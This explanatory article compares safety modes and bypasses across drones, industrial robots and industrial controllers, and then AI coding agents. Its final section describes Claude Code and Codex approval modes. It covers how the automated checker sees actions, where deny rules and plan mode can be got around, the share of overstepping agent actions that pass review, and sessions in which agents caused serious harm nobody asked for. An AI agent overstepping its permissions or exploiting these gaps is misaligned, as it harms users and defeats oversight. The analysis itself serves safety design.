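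A rough calculation helps to show how large an effect would have to be before such data could reveal it. Suppose that DJI drones would account for 70% of all incursions if nothing blocked them, and that the geofence stopped a fraction b of those. Removing it then multiplies total incursions by

1 / (1 − 0.7b)

If the geofence stopped 80% of would-be incursions by DJI drones, the total would rise by a factor of about 2.3, which should be visible even in poor data. If it stopped 10%, the total would rise by only about 8%, which ordinary year-to-year variation would easily hide. The rise would also be gradual, because DJI's change reached each drone only when its owner installed the update.

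DJI wrote in January 2025 that a year of warnings in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk". Without published figures, this could mean either that the risk did not rise or that nobody measured it. The European rollout would be a good basis for a study because Germany and France changed several months before Finland and Estonia. Researchers could compare signals from identified DJI drones near airports in the early countries with those in the late ones over the same months. Comparing DJI drones with other brands in the same places would help separate the effect of the geofence from general growth in flying.

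### Rules in Europe, the United States and China

None of the main European, American and Chinese rules simply makes DJI's old geofence compulsory.

| Rule | Effect | What the operator may lift |
|---|---|---|
| EU geo-awareness | Warns | The operator can fly on past the warning |
| US Remote ID | Identifies | Nothing, but some light drones are exempt |
| China's activation standard | Blocks all flight until the owner registers | Nothing |
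| China's identification standard | Identifies | Nothing |

#### The European Union warns

Since January 2024, manufacturers have had to let users download and display the official maps of restricted zones, according to DJI. The operator is responsible for having the latest version. On the Avata 2, the app warns the pilot when the drone comes within 160 metres of a zone horizontally or 40 metres vertically. DJI's *EU Compliance Sample* (2024) states that software developers must also support remote identification.

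A warning suits these maps better than a block would, at least for height, because the pilot can see the terrain. Authorities may define a zone's limits by height above the ground or above sea level, but the Avata 2 measures only its height above the takeoff point. If a pilot launches from a hilltop 60 metres above a valley and flies out level, the drone is 60 metres above the valley floor, but the display still reads zero. A geofence using that number could let a drone into a forbidden zone or stop one that was flying legally.

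#### The United States identifies

American law relies on Remote ID, which operators are not allowed to disable. Manufacturers must make the system tamper-resistant, and a pilot whose drone stops broadcasting must land as soon as practicable. Remote ID applies in every flight mode and to every kind of pilot, but it doesn't prevent a drone from entering any area. It makes careless pilots easier to find after a flight, and pilots who know about it may fly more carefully.

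The Remote ID exemption is a serious gap. Welsh told Hollister that the FAA does not require Remote ID on drones under 250 grams. Hollister believed the drone in the Los Angeles collision was too light to need it, and DJI said it didn't know whether the drone had been broadcasting. DJI gave the FBI the purchaser's email address and shipping information. That worked because investigators had a damaged drone to trace, which they won't have when a pilot flies past an airport and takes the drone home.

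#### China identifies the owner before the first flight

China has gone furthest, with two mandatory national standards that took effect on 1 May 2026. According to Xinhua (2025), the first requires that a drone not work before activation or after deactivation. To activate a drone, the owner must submit proof of identity, the model and serial number, and the intended use, according to Sixth Tone (2025).

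Requiring registration limits who can fly a drone but not where they can fly it. In the notation of the union rule, M(p) is empty for anyone who has not registered, but registration itself does not reduce A(m), so a registered owner can still fly towards an airport. The requirement should deter owners who don't want to be traced. It does less to stop a thief, who can presumably fly an activated drone until someone deactivates it.

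The second standard requires drones to continuously transmit their identity, position, speed and status. This information goes to both regulators and the public, according to ICAO's *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China*. Drones made since May 2026 must also report directly to the aviation regulator's platform, according to LexisNexis. Chinascope's *China Announces Mandates of National Real-Name Registration and Identification of Civilian Drones* adds that manufacturers must protect the identification system against tampering and store flight data.

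Direct reporting fixes a weakness of the American system, which works only when someone with a receiver is close enough to pick up the broadcast. A regulator who can see a drone approaching a firefighting plane could at least warn the crew in time. But direct reporting also gives the state a record of where every compliant drone flies and who owns it, including drones flown by journalists and protesters.

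Older drones will limit the effect of these rules for some time. Caixin's *China to Require Real-Name Registration for All New Drones* (2025) describes the activation requirement as applying to newly purchased drones. The direct reporting duty depends on when the drone was built, so someone who wants to avoid both requirements can look for a used one.

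## Industrial robots worked on with the guards open

Factories sometimes have to open the fence around a robot, but safety standards require much stronger substitutes than the dismissible warning that replaced most of DJI's geofence. In normal production, a fence or light curtain keeps people away from the arm, and an interlock (a switch on the gate) stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. When a worker has to go inside with the power on, a separate operating mode suspends the interlock but limits the robot to a low speed, requires the worker to keep holding a switch, and blocks commands from anyone else. AI coding agents can similarly replace approval prompts with an automated check.

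Taking manual control of a car, robotaxi or drone often frees the user from limits, but an industrial robot's manual mode usually permits far less than its automatic mode. In the notation of the union rule, its A(m) is small. Workers often find such modes too restrictive for the job, so some disable or bypass the guard and work next to the robot while it is running normally.

### Why people go inside with the power on

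The safest way to work on a robot is to cut its power and lock the switch, a procedure called lockout, but some jobs require the robot to move. To teach a robot a weld, for example, a programmer steers the arm from point to point with a handheld control called a teach pendant and stores each position. Someone has to see from close up whether the torch meets the seam. Fault-finding can also require power, because nobody can work out why a gripper drops one part in ten while it is off. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, accepts in its guide to industrial robots that some setting work has to happen inside the guarded area.

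When repairs or fault-finding need power, OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, advises workers to put the robot in manual mode. Its technical manual also describes how trained people get hurt. Some tell a ceiling-mounted robot to move left and it moves right, because its left is the worker's right. Others are hurrying to restart production. OSHA says the most common problem is that people become so familiar with a robot that they stand somewhere dangerous. More training would probably do little about that, so the limits that replace the fence in manual mode have to protect experts too.

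### What has to happen before the arm moves

A worker first selects the robot's mode. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary of the international robot standard by the American standards body ANSI, describes a selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch. Each position allows only one mode, and the standard covers automatic, manual reduced-speed and manual high-speed operation. DGUV adds that the key should be removable in every position. A programmer can then switch to manual, take the key and go in. While the programmer has the key, nobody outside can switch the robot back to automatic, so that mode is missing from everyone else's M(p).

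An access code can replace the key, but a colleague may know the code. DGUV accepts codes only if they are as safe as a key.

The worker then has to hold an enabling device, usually a switch on the teach pendant. It has three positions:

| Position | What the worker's hand is doing | Can the robot move? |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Nothing, or letting go in alarm | No |
| Middle | Squeezing gently | Yes |
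| Fully pressed | Clenching in alarm | No |

A frightened person may let go of the switch or grip it harder. Older two-position switches stop the robot only when released. According to DGUV, robots built since February 2007 have to use three-position switches, which also stop the robot when squeezed hard. Relaxing a clenched hand back to the middle position must not re-enable movement, because a frightened person's grip may loosen before the danger has passed.

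The enabling device only permits the arm to move. The worker has to also hold down a second control, called a hold-to-run control, to make it move. The arm stops when the worker releases either one.

The enabling device needs fault-tolerant circuits, but the hold-to-run control does not. DGUV warns that if the hold-to-run control develops a fault, squeezing the enabling device could be enough to start the arm, and recommends telling workers this in training.

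The robot must take commands from only one place at a time. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) lists this "single-point-of-control" among the robot's safety functions. While the pendant controls the robot, no other panel or computer may start it. OSHA describes an accident in which a colleague accidentally tripped an assembly robot's power switch while a maintenance worker was servicing it, and the arm struck the worker's hand.

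The same principle applies to the machines around the robot. A conveyor or clamp can injure a programmer who is watching the arm, and an enabling device wired to that equipment stops it too. DGUV's guide assumes that only the programmer is inside. Anyone else who has to be there needs extra protection, such as a second enabling device. Without such protection, that person depends on how quickly the programmer notices the danger and reacts.

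### The 250 mm/s limit

In manual reduced-speed mode, the robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres (about 10 inches) per second. OSHA (1987) noted in a directive that the American standard already recommended this limit for teaching.

The limit gives people time to react. Suppose that half a second passes between the arm's first wrong movement and its standstill, including the worker's reaction and the robot's stopping time. If the arm keeps its full speed throughout, it travels

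d = v × t

where v is its speed and t is the half second. At 250 mm/s that is 125 millimetres, a little more than the width of a hand. At 2 metres per second it is a full metre, and the same arm also has 64 times as much kinetic energy. These are upper limits, because the arm slows down before it stops. If it brakes evenly over the last 0.2 seconds, the distances fall to 100 millimetres and 0.8 metres.

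A slow arm can still crush a hand. If a worker's fingers are 50 mm from a metal fixture and the arm is closing the gap at 250 mm/s, the worker has 0.2 seconds to pull away, too little time for most people to react. DGUV therefore recommends a lower speed wherever the robot could crush or shear something. At 50 mm/s, the arm would move 25 mm in half a second. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a study of severe injury reports sent to OSHA, recommends that measures to limit harm after contact focus on finger amputations.

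The effect of the speed limit also depends on which part of the robot it applies to. DGUV's guide, written for an earlier edition of the standard, measures speed at the tool holder. Suppose an arm turns about its base, with the tool holder one metre from the axis and a welding torch extending half a metre beyond it. When the holder moves at 250 mm/s, the tip of the torch moves at 375 mm/s and covers about 190 millimetres in half a second. The second part of the 2025 standard closes this gap by applying the limit to "accessible moving parts", according to *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a discussion on the user forum of the robot maker Universal Robots. OSHA's manual had already recommended applying it to every part of the installation.

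### Full speed with the guards open

A program that runs well at 250 mm/s can fail at production speed because the arm overshoots or a part slips out of the gripper. Manual high-speed mode lets workers test for such failures. The guards can be open while the arm moves at up to its full operating speed, so most of the workers' protection has to come from measures other than low speed.

DGUV's guide gives the conditions for high speed under the earlier edition. The worker has to select it deliberately, with an additional button press, and still has to hold both the enabling device and the hold-to-run control. There must also be a protected place to stand, with at least half a metre between the fence and the robot.

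Half a metre is much too short a stopping distance for an arm moving at 2 metres per second, which crosses it in a quarter of a second. The space protects the worker only if the arm can't enter it, so the robot needs a limit on its range. This can be a mechanical stop or, more often in new installations, software that monitors the arm's position through separate safety circuits. DGUV also warns about using this mode on several robots in one cell, because a place that is safe from one arm may be within reach of another.

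If nobody uses the enabling device for more than five minutes, the high-speed option turns off and the worker has to select it again. Like the 15-minute timer on truck emergency brakes, this happens automatically. It protects a programmer who stops to edit the program and forgets that the robot is still set to full speed. DGUV says the timer does not count as a safety function, so designers don't have to build it to the same standard as the enabling device. That seems right, because the worker still has to hold the enabling device for the arm to move.

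### What changed in 2025

ISO published the new edition in February 2025, replacing the one from 2011. It lists new requirements for modes and cybersecurity among the main changes. It puts robots too weak to pose a significant hazard in Class I and all others, which should be the vast majority, in Class II.

The change to speed monitoring is probably the most useful one for people working inside the fence. DGUV explains that the 2011 edition let a manufacturer leave the 250 mm/s limit without a safety-rated monitor and rely on the enabling device alone, if the risk assessment supported this. Such a limit resembles one in the planner, because the control software orders a slow movement but nothing independent checks the result. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) explains that the draft of the new edition required safe monitoring for Class II robots in reduced-speed mode. A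 monitor that stops an arm when it moves too fast is a gate that still works when the control software makes a mistake.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by standards committee member Matthias Umbreit, confirms that the second part of the published standard makes reduced speed a mandatory safety function. It also explains that the old edition generally required two-channel circuits, in which one channel can fail without disabling the safeguard. The new edition sets a default reliability for each function, which designers can depart from after a more thorough risk assessment.

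KEBA reports that one option in the draft was to show fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per 10 million hours. That limit is about one failure in 258 years of continuous running. KEBA also puts the number of industrial robots in use at almost 3.5 million. If each spent 50 hours a year in manual mode with a speed monitor that only just met this threshold, about 78 monitors a year would fail during such work. A failed monitor hurts somebody only if the arm also moves too fast and the worker can't stop it in time. The possibility of such failures is why the standard doesn't rely on the speed limit alone.

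### European law on open guards

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), known as the Machinery Directive, applies similar principles to machines in general. Point 1.2.5 of its Annex I requires a lockable mode selector, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators, on machines whose modes need different protection. If a machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, the selector must impose four conditions at once:

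| Condition | What it means for a robot |
|---|---|
| All other modes are off | Nobody can start automatic operation from another panel |
| Dangerous functions need sustained action | The arm stops when the worker lets go |
| They run only at reduced risk, without hazards from linked sequences | The arm moves slowly, and one step can't set off a dangerous chain of others |
| Acting on a sensor can't start them | Wiping or blocking a light sensor doesn't restart the arm |

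The condition about sensors is easy to overlook. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume its program, and the robot hit him, even though he hadn't touched anything that looked like a control.

If a machine can't meet all four conditions at once, the selector must activate other measures that make the working area adequately safe. Manual high-speed operation arguably needs this clause, because running a robot at full speed is hard to describe as a reduced risk. The operator must also be able to control the parts from where he or she is adjusting them.

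The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* will replace the Directive. It keeps the rule on operating modes under the same number, 1.2.5, and adds a requirement to protect machines against corruption, which covers accidental and deliberate changes to safety-related software. According to KEBA, the Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. Unlike the Directive, it does not need national laws to implement it.

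According to IBF Solutions, the EU did not recognise the 2025 robot standards under the Directive until 7 September 2026, little more than four months before the Directive's replacement. Recognition gave manufacturers a clear route to compliance, because those who follow the standards can presume that a robot meets the legal requirements they cover.

These are rules for putting machines on the market. They don't require a factory to replace a robot it bought years ago, and they can't stop an employee from bypassing a guard after installation.

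### Deaths during maintenance

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched official records of fatal injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots, or about 1.6 a year. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck or otherwise touched the victim. Maintenance appears in the records of 24 of the 41 deaths (58.5%). Of the 17 that include the type of maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault.

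Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases from the first half of the period and 73% of those from the second. Much of the increase could reflect more detailed case descriptions rather than more dangerous maintenance. Officials expanded the space for descriptions in 2011, and the share that named the type of robot rose from 53% to 91%.

The figures also don't show how many of the robots were in manual mode. In the individual investigations Layne describes, the victims were near powered robots that nobody had properly shut down or locked. One was trying to remove debris from a driverless forklift when it started moving again and crushed him. These deaths are therefore poor evidence against the 250 mm/s limit or the enabling device. They suggest that the greater danger comes from entering without locking out the power or selecting a mode meant for the job.

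### How often people defeat guards

The best-known evidence on defeated guards comes from German accident insurers. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) combined a survey of about 1,000 safety experts with an investigation of about 200 machines. The survey covered industrial machinery in general, not only robots.

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports an average estimate, from 940 questionnaires, that workers in metalworking companies had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%. DGUV announced the result as 37% of machines, which is a different quantity because one machine can have several protective devices. Both figures are based on experts' estimates rather than counts.

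Inspectors examined 202 cases in detail and found several reasons why people defeated guards. The guards slowed the work down or blocked the view of it, operators rated the danger much lower than inspectors did, and often nothing happened to those who defeated a guard. Most of the machines were recent and carried the CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules), so old technology was not the main cause. In some cases the supplier had explained how to defeat the guard and provided the tools.

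DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a lower overall figure from a later survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, conducted from 2020 to 2022. Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on 17.2%. Permanent defeat is especially dangerous because the next person to use the machine may not know about it.

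The closest available comparison between the two surveys shows no improvement. The 2006 estimate of 37% was for metalworking, and the later survey's figure for wood and metal companies was 39.6%, although the two groups don't match exactly and one survey estimated devices while the other estimated machines. The later survey's overall figure was lower, at 27.2%, and 57.3% of respondents believed that the practice had become less common over the previous decade. That survey recruited people through trade fairs and social media, so it may have attracted those who had seen the problem at work.

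EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a notice from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives an estimate that defeated safeguards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal. If that is right, defeated safeguards cause harm far more often than robots alone do.

Just over half of the respondents to the later survey said that a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents put the share of affected machines at 33%, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and they were twice as likely to report an accident caused by it (36.8% against 17.9%). DGUV attributes the difference to managers' influence. Part of the difference comes from the comparison itself, because a manager can't know about a defeated guard in a company that has none. But workers plausibly defeat more guards when a manager has seen it and said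 nothing.

### When the work mode doesn't fit the work

People mostly defeat guards during the jobs that special work modes are supposed to make possible. In DGUV's later survey, 63.3% of respondents named fault-finding and fault clearance among the tasks for which guards were most often defeated, 52.1% named setting up and 51.1% named repair. Similarly, when researchers in the 2006 study asked in which modes tampering was necessary, respondents named fault-finding on the machine 423 times, setting 372 times and automatic operation only 143 times.

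Workers sometimes have to defeat a safeguard to do their jobs. Lüken and colleagues found machines with operating modes that nobody could use without defeating a safeguard, and some maintenance that was impossible with the guards in place. When a safeguard blocks the work like this, the worker who has to get the machine running again will find a way around it. DGUV says that workers have an incentive to defeat a guard if the manufacturer provides no safe mode for a job or an inadequate one.

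A mode can also be usable but slow. Suppose a part jams 20 times in a shift, and clearing each jam through the proper mode takes two minutes longer than reaching past a defeated guard. The proper mode then adds 40 minutes per shift, and the worker may have to explain the lost production to a supervisor. If a redesign cuts the extra time to 20 seconds per jam, the total falls to less than seven minutes. That would probably improve safety more than a sterner warning sign would, and preventing the jams would improve it further.

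Defeating the gate interlock also lets a worker stand beside the arm in automatic mode, where it moves at full speed and the worker doesn't have to hold an enabling switch. By the union rule, a slow and well-protected manual mode doesn't help if the same person can easily use automatic mode with the gate open.

In 2019, Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah reviewed research on the incentives for defeating guards and grouped them under ergonomics, productivity, the machine and its safeguards, workers' behaviour and the company's climate. *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (Haghighi, 2020) presents a way to estimate how likely people are to bypass a particular safeguard. This helps designers, who can fix a poor view or a slow restart before selling the machine but have little control over the customer's production targets.

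#### The remedies in ISO 14119

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, addresses the reasons people defeat interlocks before the methods they use. Fortress Safety, an interlock maker, describes the standard's four-step process in *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a page about an edition that ISO has since revised. The designer first chooses and installs the interlock properly, then checks each task in each operating mode for reasons to defeat it. If a task is impossible or much slower with the guard working, the designer should change the machine, for instance by adding a suitable mode or a window.

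The standard moves on to making defeat harder only if a motive for it remains. Designers can place switches out of reach, use coded parts that an ordinary substitute can't imitate, choose fixings that workers can't easily undo, or have the control system check for implausible signals. For example, if a gate's switch registers no opening during a week of production, it may have been defeated.

This order makes sense because a stronger lock on a badly designed machine makes the lockout worse, and people with tools and a production target will probably defeat it too. The later German survey offers some support. In it, 45.4% of respondents said that people defeated movable guards frequently or permanently, but only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers. DGUV attributes the difference to workers finding these devices less of a hindrance.

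*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) observes that bypassing remains common despite such standards. A designer may not foresee every job, and a buyer may choose a cheaper machine without the extra mode. In the German survey, 22.6% of respondents said their companies did not consider the risk that safeguards would be defeated when buying machinery, and 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat safeguards during commissioning or servicing.

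### A key left in the programming position

A mode switch can also fail because somebody forgets to turn it back after using it correctly. In 2017 attackers installed malware known as Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers shut the plant down in an emergency. Each had a physical key switch, and the attack could succeed only with the switch in the "PROGRAM" position, according to *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial cybersecurity team.

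The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. Errors in the attackers' software caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down safely. Investigators then discovered the intrusion. Without those errors, the attackers might have kept control of a system meant to prevent explosions and toxic releases.

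The key switch was a sensible safeguard because nobody can turn a physical key over a network. But once an authorised person had left it in the programming position, a remote attacker could use the programming mode. In the notation of the union rule, this added the programming mode to M(p) for anyone who could reach the controller through the network.

ICS-CERT says that nobody should leave the controllers in "PROGRAM", and that operators' screens should show an alarm whenever a switch is in that position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) adds that staff should remove the key and secure it. The FBI recommends regular audits of the keys and a formal procedure for changing the switch position. The alarm is probably the most valuable of these measures because it works even when someone forgets the switch.

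The problem was still current in July 2026, when the FBI (2026) and other agencies issued an American advisory telling owners of certain Rockwell Automation controllers to put the physical mode switch in the run position. A robot's enabling device avoids the mistake of leaving a switch in the wrong position, because permission to move ends when the worker lets go. Nobody could hold a switch through hours of programming a safety controller, so programming mode needs an alarm or a time limit instead.

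## Approval and bypass modes in AI coding agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do programming work on a user's computer. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. It can do almost anything the user's account can do, including deleting files, sending data over the internet and changing systems that customers depend on.

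In Claude Code, "Manual" is an approval mode in which the agent does all the work but stops before most actions and waits for the user to agree. The manual setting therefore adds human checks, which is nearly the opposite of what "manual" means in a car or a drone. The setting with the fewest limits is a bypass mode, in which the agent works without approval prompts or an automated check, so a user who wants to escape the limits gives the agent more autonomy.

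### Where the checks sit

The language model inside a coding agent can't touch the computer by itself. It produces a request, such as a command to run or a file to change, and an ordinary program on the user's machine carries it out. That program can apply several kinds of check:

- An **approval prompt** shows the request to the user, who accepts or refuses it.
- **Allow and deny rules** settle some requests in advance. A user might let the agent run the project's tests and bar it from a folder of passwords.
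- An **automated checker**, which is a second language model, reads the request and blocks it if it looks dangerous.
- A **sandbox** makes the operating system refuse certain actions, such as writing outside the project folder, whatever command the agent runs.

Prompts, rules and checkers work only if somebody or something recognises a dangerous request. A sandbox is closer to a hardware limit because it doesn't depend on that recognition. For example, a deny rule in Claude Code can stop Claude's file tools and common commands from writing to a folder, but a script that opens files itself can still write there. Anthropic warns about this in its documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, and recommends a sandbox for that case.

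Telling the agent not to do something is weaker than any of these checks. Anthropic explains that the Claude Code program enforces permission rules, while instructions only influence what the model tries to do. An instruction therefore works through the planner. Claude Code's checker also blocks actions that the user has ruled out in conversation, but it finds these boundaries by rereading the conversation each time. A boundary is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it.

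### Claude Code's modes

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists by what the agent can do without asking:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking a person |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands in the project folder |
| Plan | Read files and run commands the checker approves, but not edit until the user accepts a plan |
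| Auto | Anything the checker doesn't block |
| Don't ask | Only what somebody approved in advance, with everything else refused |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Claude Code used to start in Manual mode. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and in later versions it is the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Automated runs start in Manual unless the developer chooses otherwise. Because nobody is present to approve actions during these runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it to be approved.

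In auto mode, ordinary file reading and editing inside the project skip the checker. Most other actions go to it, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network requests. By default, it blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data to outside addresses.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. The checker received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it had read. This prevented the agent from persuading the checker to approve an action, and kept hostile text on web pages from reaching the checker directly. However, the checker sometimes could not determine where a detail came from. If the agent tried to cancel a particular job, for example, the checker could not determine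 whether the agent had looked up the job's name or invented it.

The March version worked in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. A slower stage then reviewed the flagged actions, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%, or about 40 actions. But it also released some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. In a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% (about nine cases).

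### What still applies in bypass mode

Claude Code applies its checks in a fixed order, and the "bypass permissions" mode comes fourth. Scripts that the user has installed to inspect each action run first, followed by deny rules and then rules that always require a prompt. The mode applies only to actions that those steps have not decided. A deny rule therefore still blocks an action in bypass mode, although an extension that the user has installed can approve some of the blocked actions.

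Several other limits apply in every mode. If an organisation has set a connected service to require approval, bypass mode doesn't remove the prompt. Some messages between separate agent sessions still wait for the user's approval. Claude Code also stops recognised attempts to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory or the root of the file system.

In a terminal, the prompt for those deletions has a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the deletion, tells the agent what to do instead and lets it carry on, which suits an agent that may be running unattended. The check can miss some commands, though, and Anthropic now offers a launch option that removes this prompt as well in bypass mode. Anthropic advises using the option only on an isolated machine that holds nothing the user needs to keep.

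Claude Code also restricts entry to bypass mode. A user can't switch to it during a session that started without it, and must accept a warning the first time. Settings included in a shared project can't turn it on, so downloading a stranger's code doesn't add bypass mode to M(p).

In a terminal session that has bypass mode available, Claude Code stops enforcing the blocks in plan mode. It still instructs the agent to plan without editing, but if the agent edits a file anyway, the edit goes through. A user who makes bypass mode available for later use and then selects plan mode for safety has only that instruction to rely on. Carmakers can create a similar problem by linking the switches for stability control and emergency braking.

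### Codex separates the boundary from the prompts

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. The sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. By default, the agent can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking. The operating system blocks network access and writing outside that folder, and the agent needs approval to go beyond these limits.

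OpenAI currently offers three modes:

| Mode | Sandbox | Who decides on requests to leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | On | The user |
| Approve for me, also called Auto-review | On | A second agent |
| Full access | Off | Nobody |

OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the middle mode "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on doesn't extend the agent's access beyond the project folder or open the network. A user can also set the approval policy to never ask while leaving the sandbox on. The agent then works within the sandbox and can't request more access. This stops the approval prompts but keeps the sandbox's limits, unlike a mode that turns off both.

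Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, which users can combine with auto mode, but auto mode doesn't require it and relies mainly on the checker's judgement. Codex relies mainly on a sandbox boundary, and judgement is needed only for requests to cross it. The boundary is more predictable, but it doesn't separate harmful actions from harmless ones on the same side, so an agent can ruin the user's own work inside the project folder without triggering a review.

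Codex has moved away from asking about each command. It once had a stricter policy under which it ran only known safe, read-only commands without approval. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had removed this policy by the end of August 2026.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so that figure isn't alarming by itself. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted somebody. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused seven. A human reviewer would have to read about 100 prompts to find one worth refusing, and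 would probably stop reading closely long before that.

Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The two rates aren't fully comparable, since people may reject a plan that is clumsy but not dangerous. Still, users evidently do read and push back when a decision seems worth their time.

Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed general programming tools that can run any code, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those ran on isolated machines, where bypass can be reasonable, so the figure doesn't show how many sessions were reckless.

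Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command that launches the interpreter for a popular programming language. They argue that friction harms security because it drives people to grant full access or approve commands carelessly. Factory workers defeat machine guards that slow them down under the same pressure, though programmers can bypass their safeguards without tools.

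When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code now suspends any rule broad enough to let commands skip the checker, and restores the rule when the user leaves that mode. Narrow rules, such as permission to run one particular test, stay in effect.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To test how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands were executed. Anthropic also tested auto mode's checker on the same commands.

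The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%) and the checker blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining combinations:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's refusal rate stayed the same.

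Letting either a person or the checker block a command would have stopped 943 commands in this study, or 89.6%, only six more than the checker stopped alone. People caught just 5% of the commands that the checker missed, a lower share than they caught overall.

#### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code, designed the comparison and published the result when it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt and can more easily notice a command that doesn't belong there. But people who know they are being tested usually take more care, and the commands were supposed to be obvious. These differences could plausibly double or triple the human score, but it would have to rise more than sixfold to match the checker's.

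The study tested the checker only on dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The separate figure of 0.4% wrongful blocks makes it unlikely that this checker did this, though the figure comes from an earlier version.

The study also compared the checker with typical users, not careful ones. In March, Anthropic wrote that moving to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. That description is still fair, although almost everyone presumably considers themselves careful. The company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

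Anthropic also searched real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting records from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users chose their own modes. A cautious user may well pick manual approval because the task is risky.

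### If people had the final word

If Claude Code asked the user whether to run each command that the checker blocked, and users decided as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 blocked commands. Only 137 of the 1,053, or 13%, would stay blocked. That is slightly fewer than people stopped with no checker, because Claude Code would not ask users about the six that the checker had wrongly allowed.

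Real sessions should go much better than this test, in which the testers saw a dangerous command presented as one more routine prompt. In a real session, a block comes with a warning that something may be wrong, and a person who has seen few other prompts that day is more likely to read it. Most blocks also never lead to an approval prompt. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the refusal, and the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed. Auto mode pauses and falls back to approval prompts only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

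The share of dangerous commands that stay blocked is roughly

S = b × (1 − f × r)

where b is the share that the checker blocks, f is the fraction of those that somebody then puts to a person, and r is the fraction of those that the person approves. The study gives b = 0.89 and r = 0.85. If every block goes to a person, f is 1 and S is 13%. If one block in ten does, S is 81%. If the warning also cuts careless approvals to half, S rises to 85%. Anthropic hasn't published f or r for real sessions, and they matter more at this point than further improvements in b.

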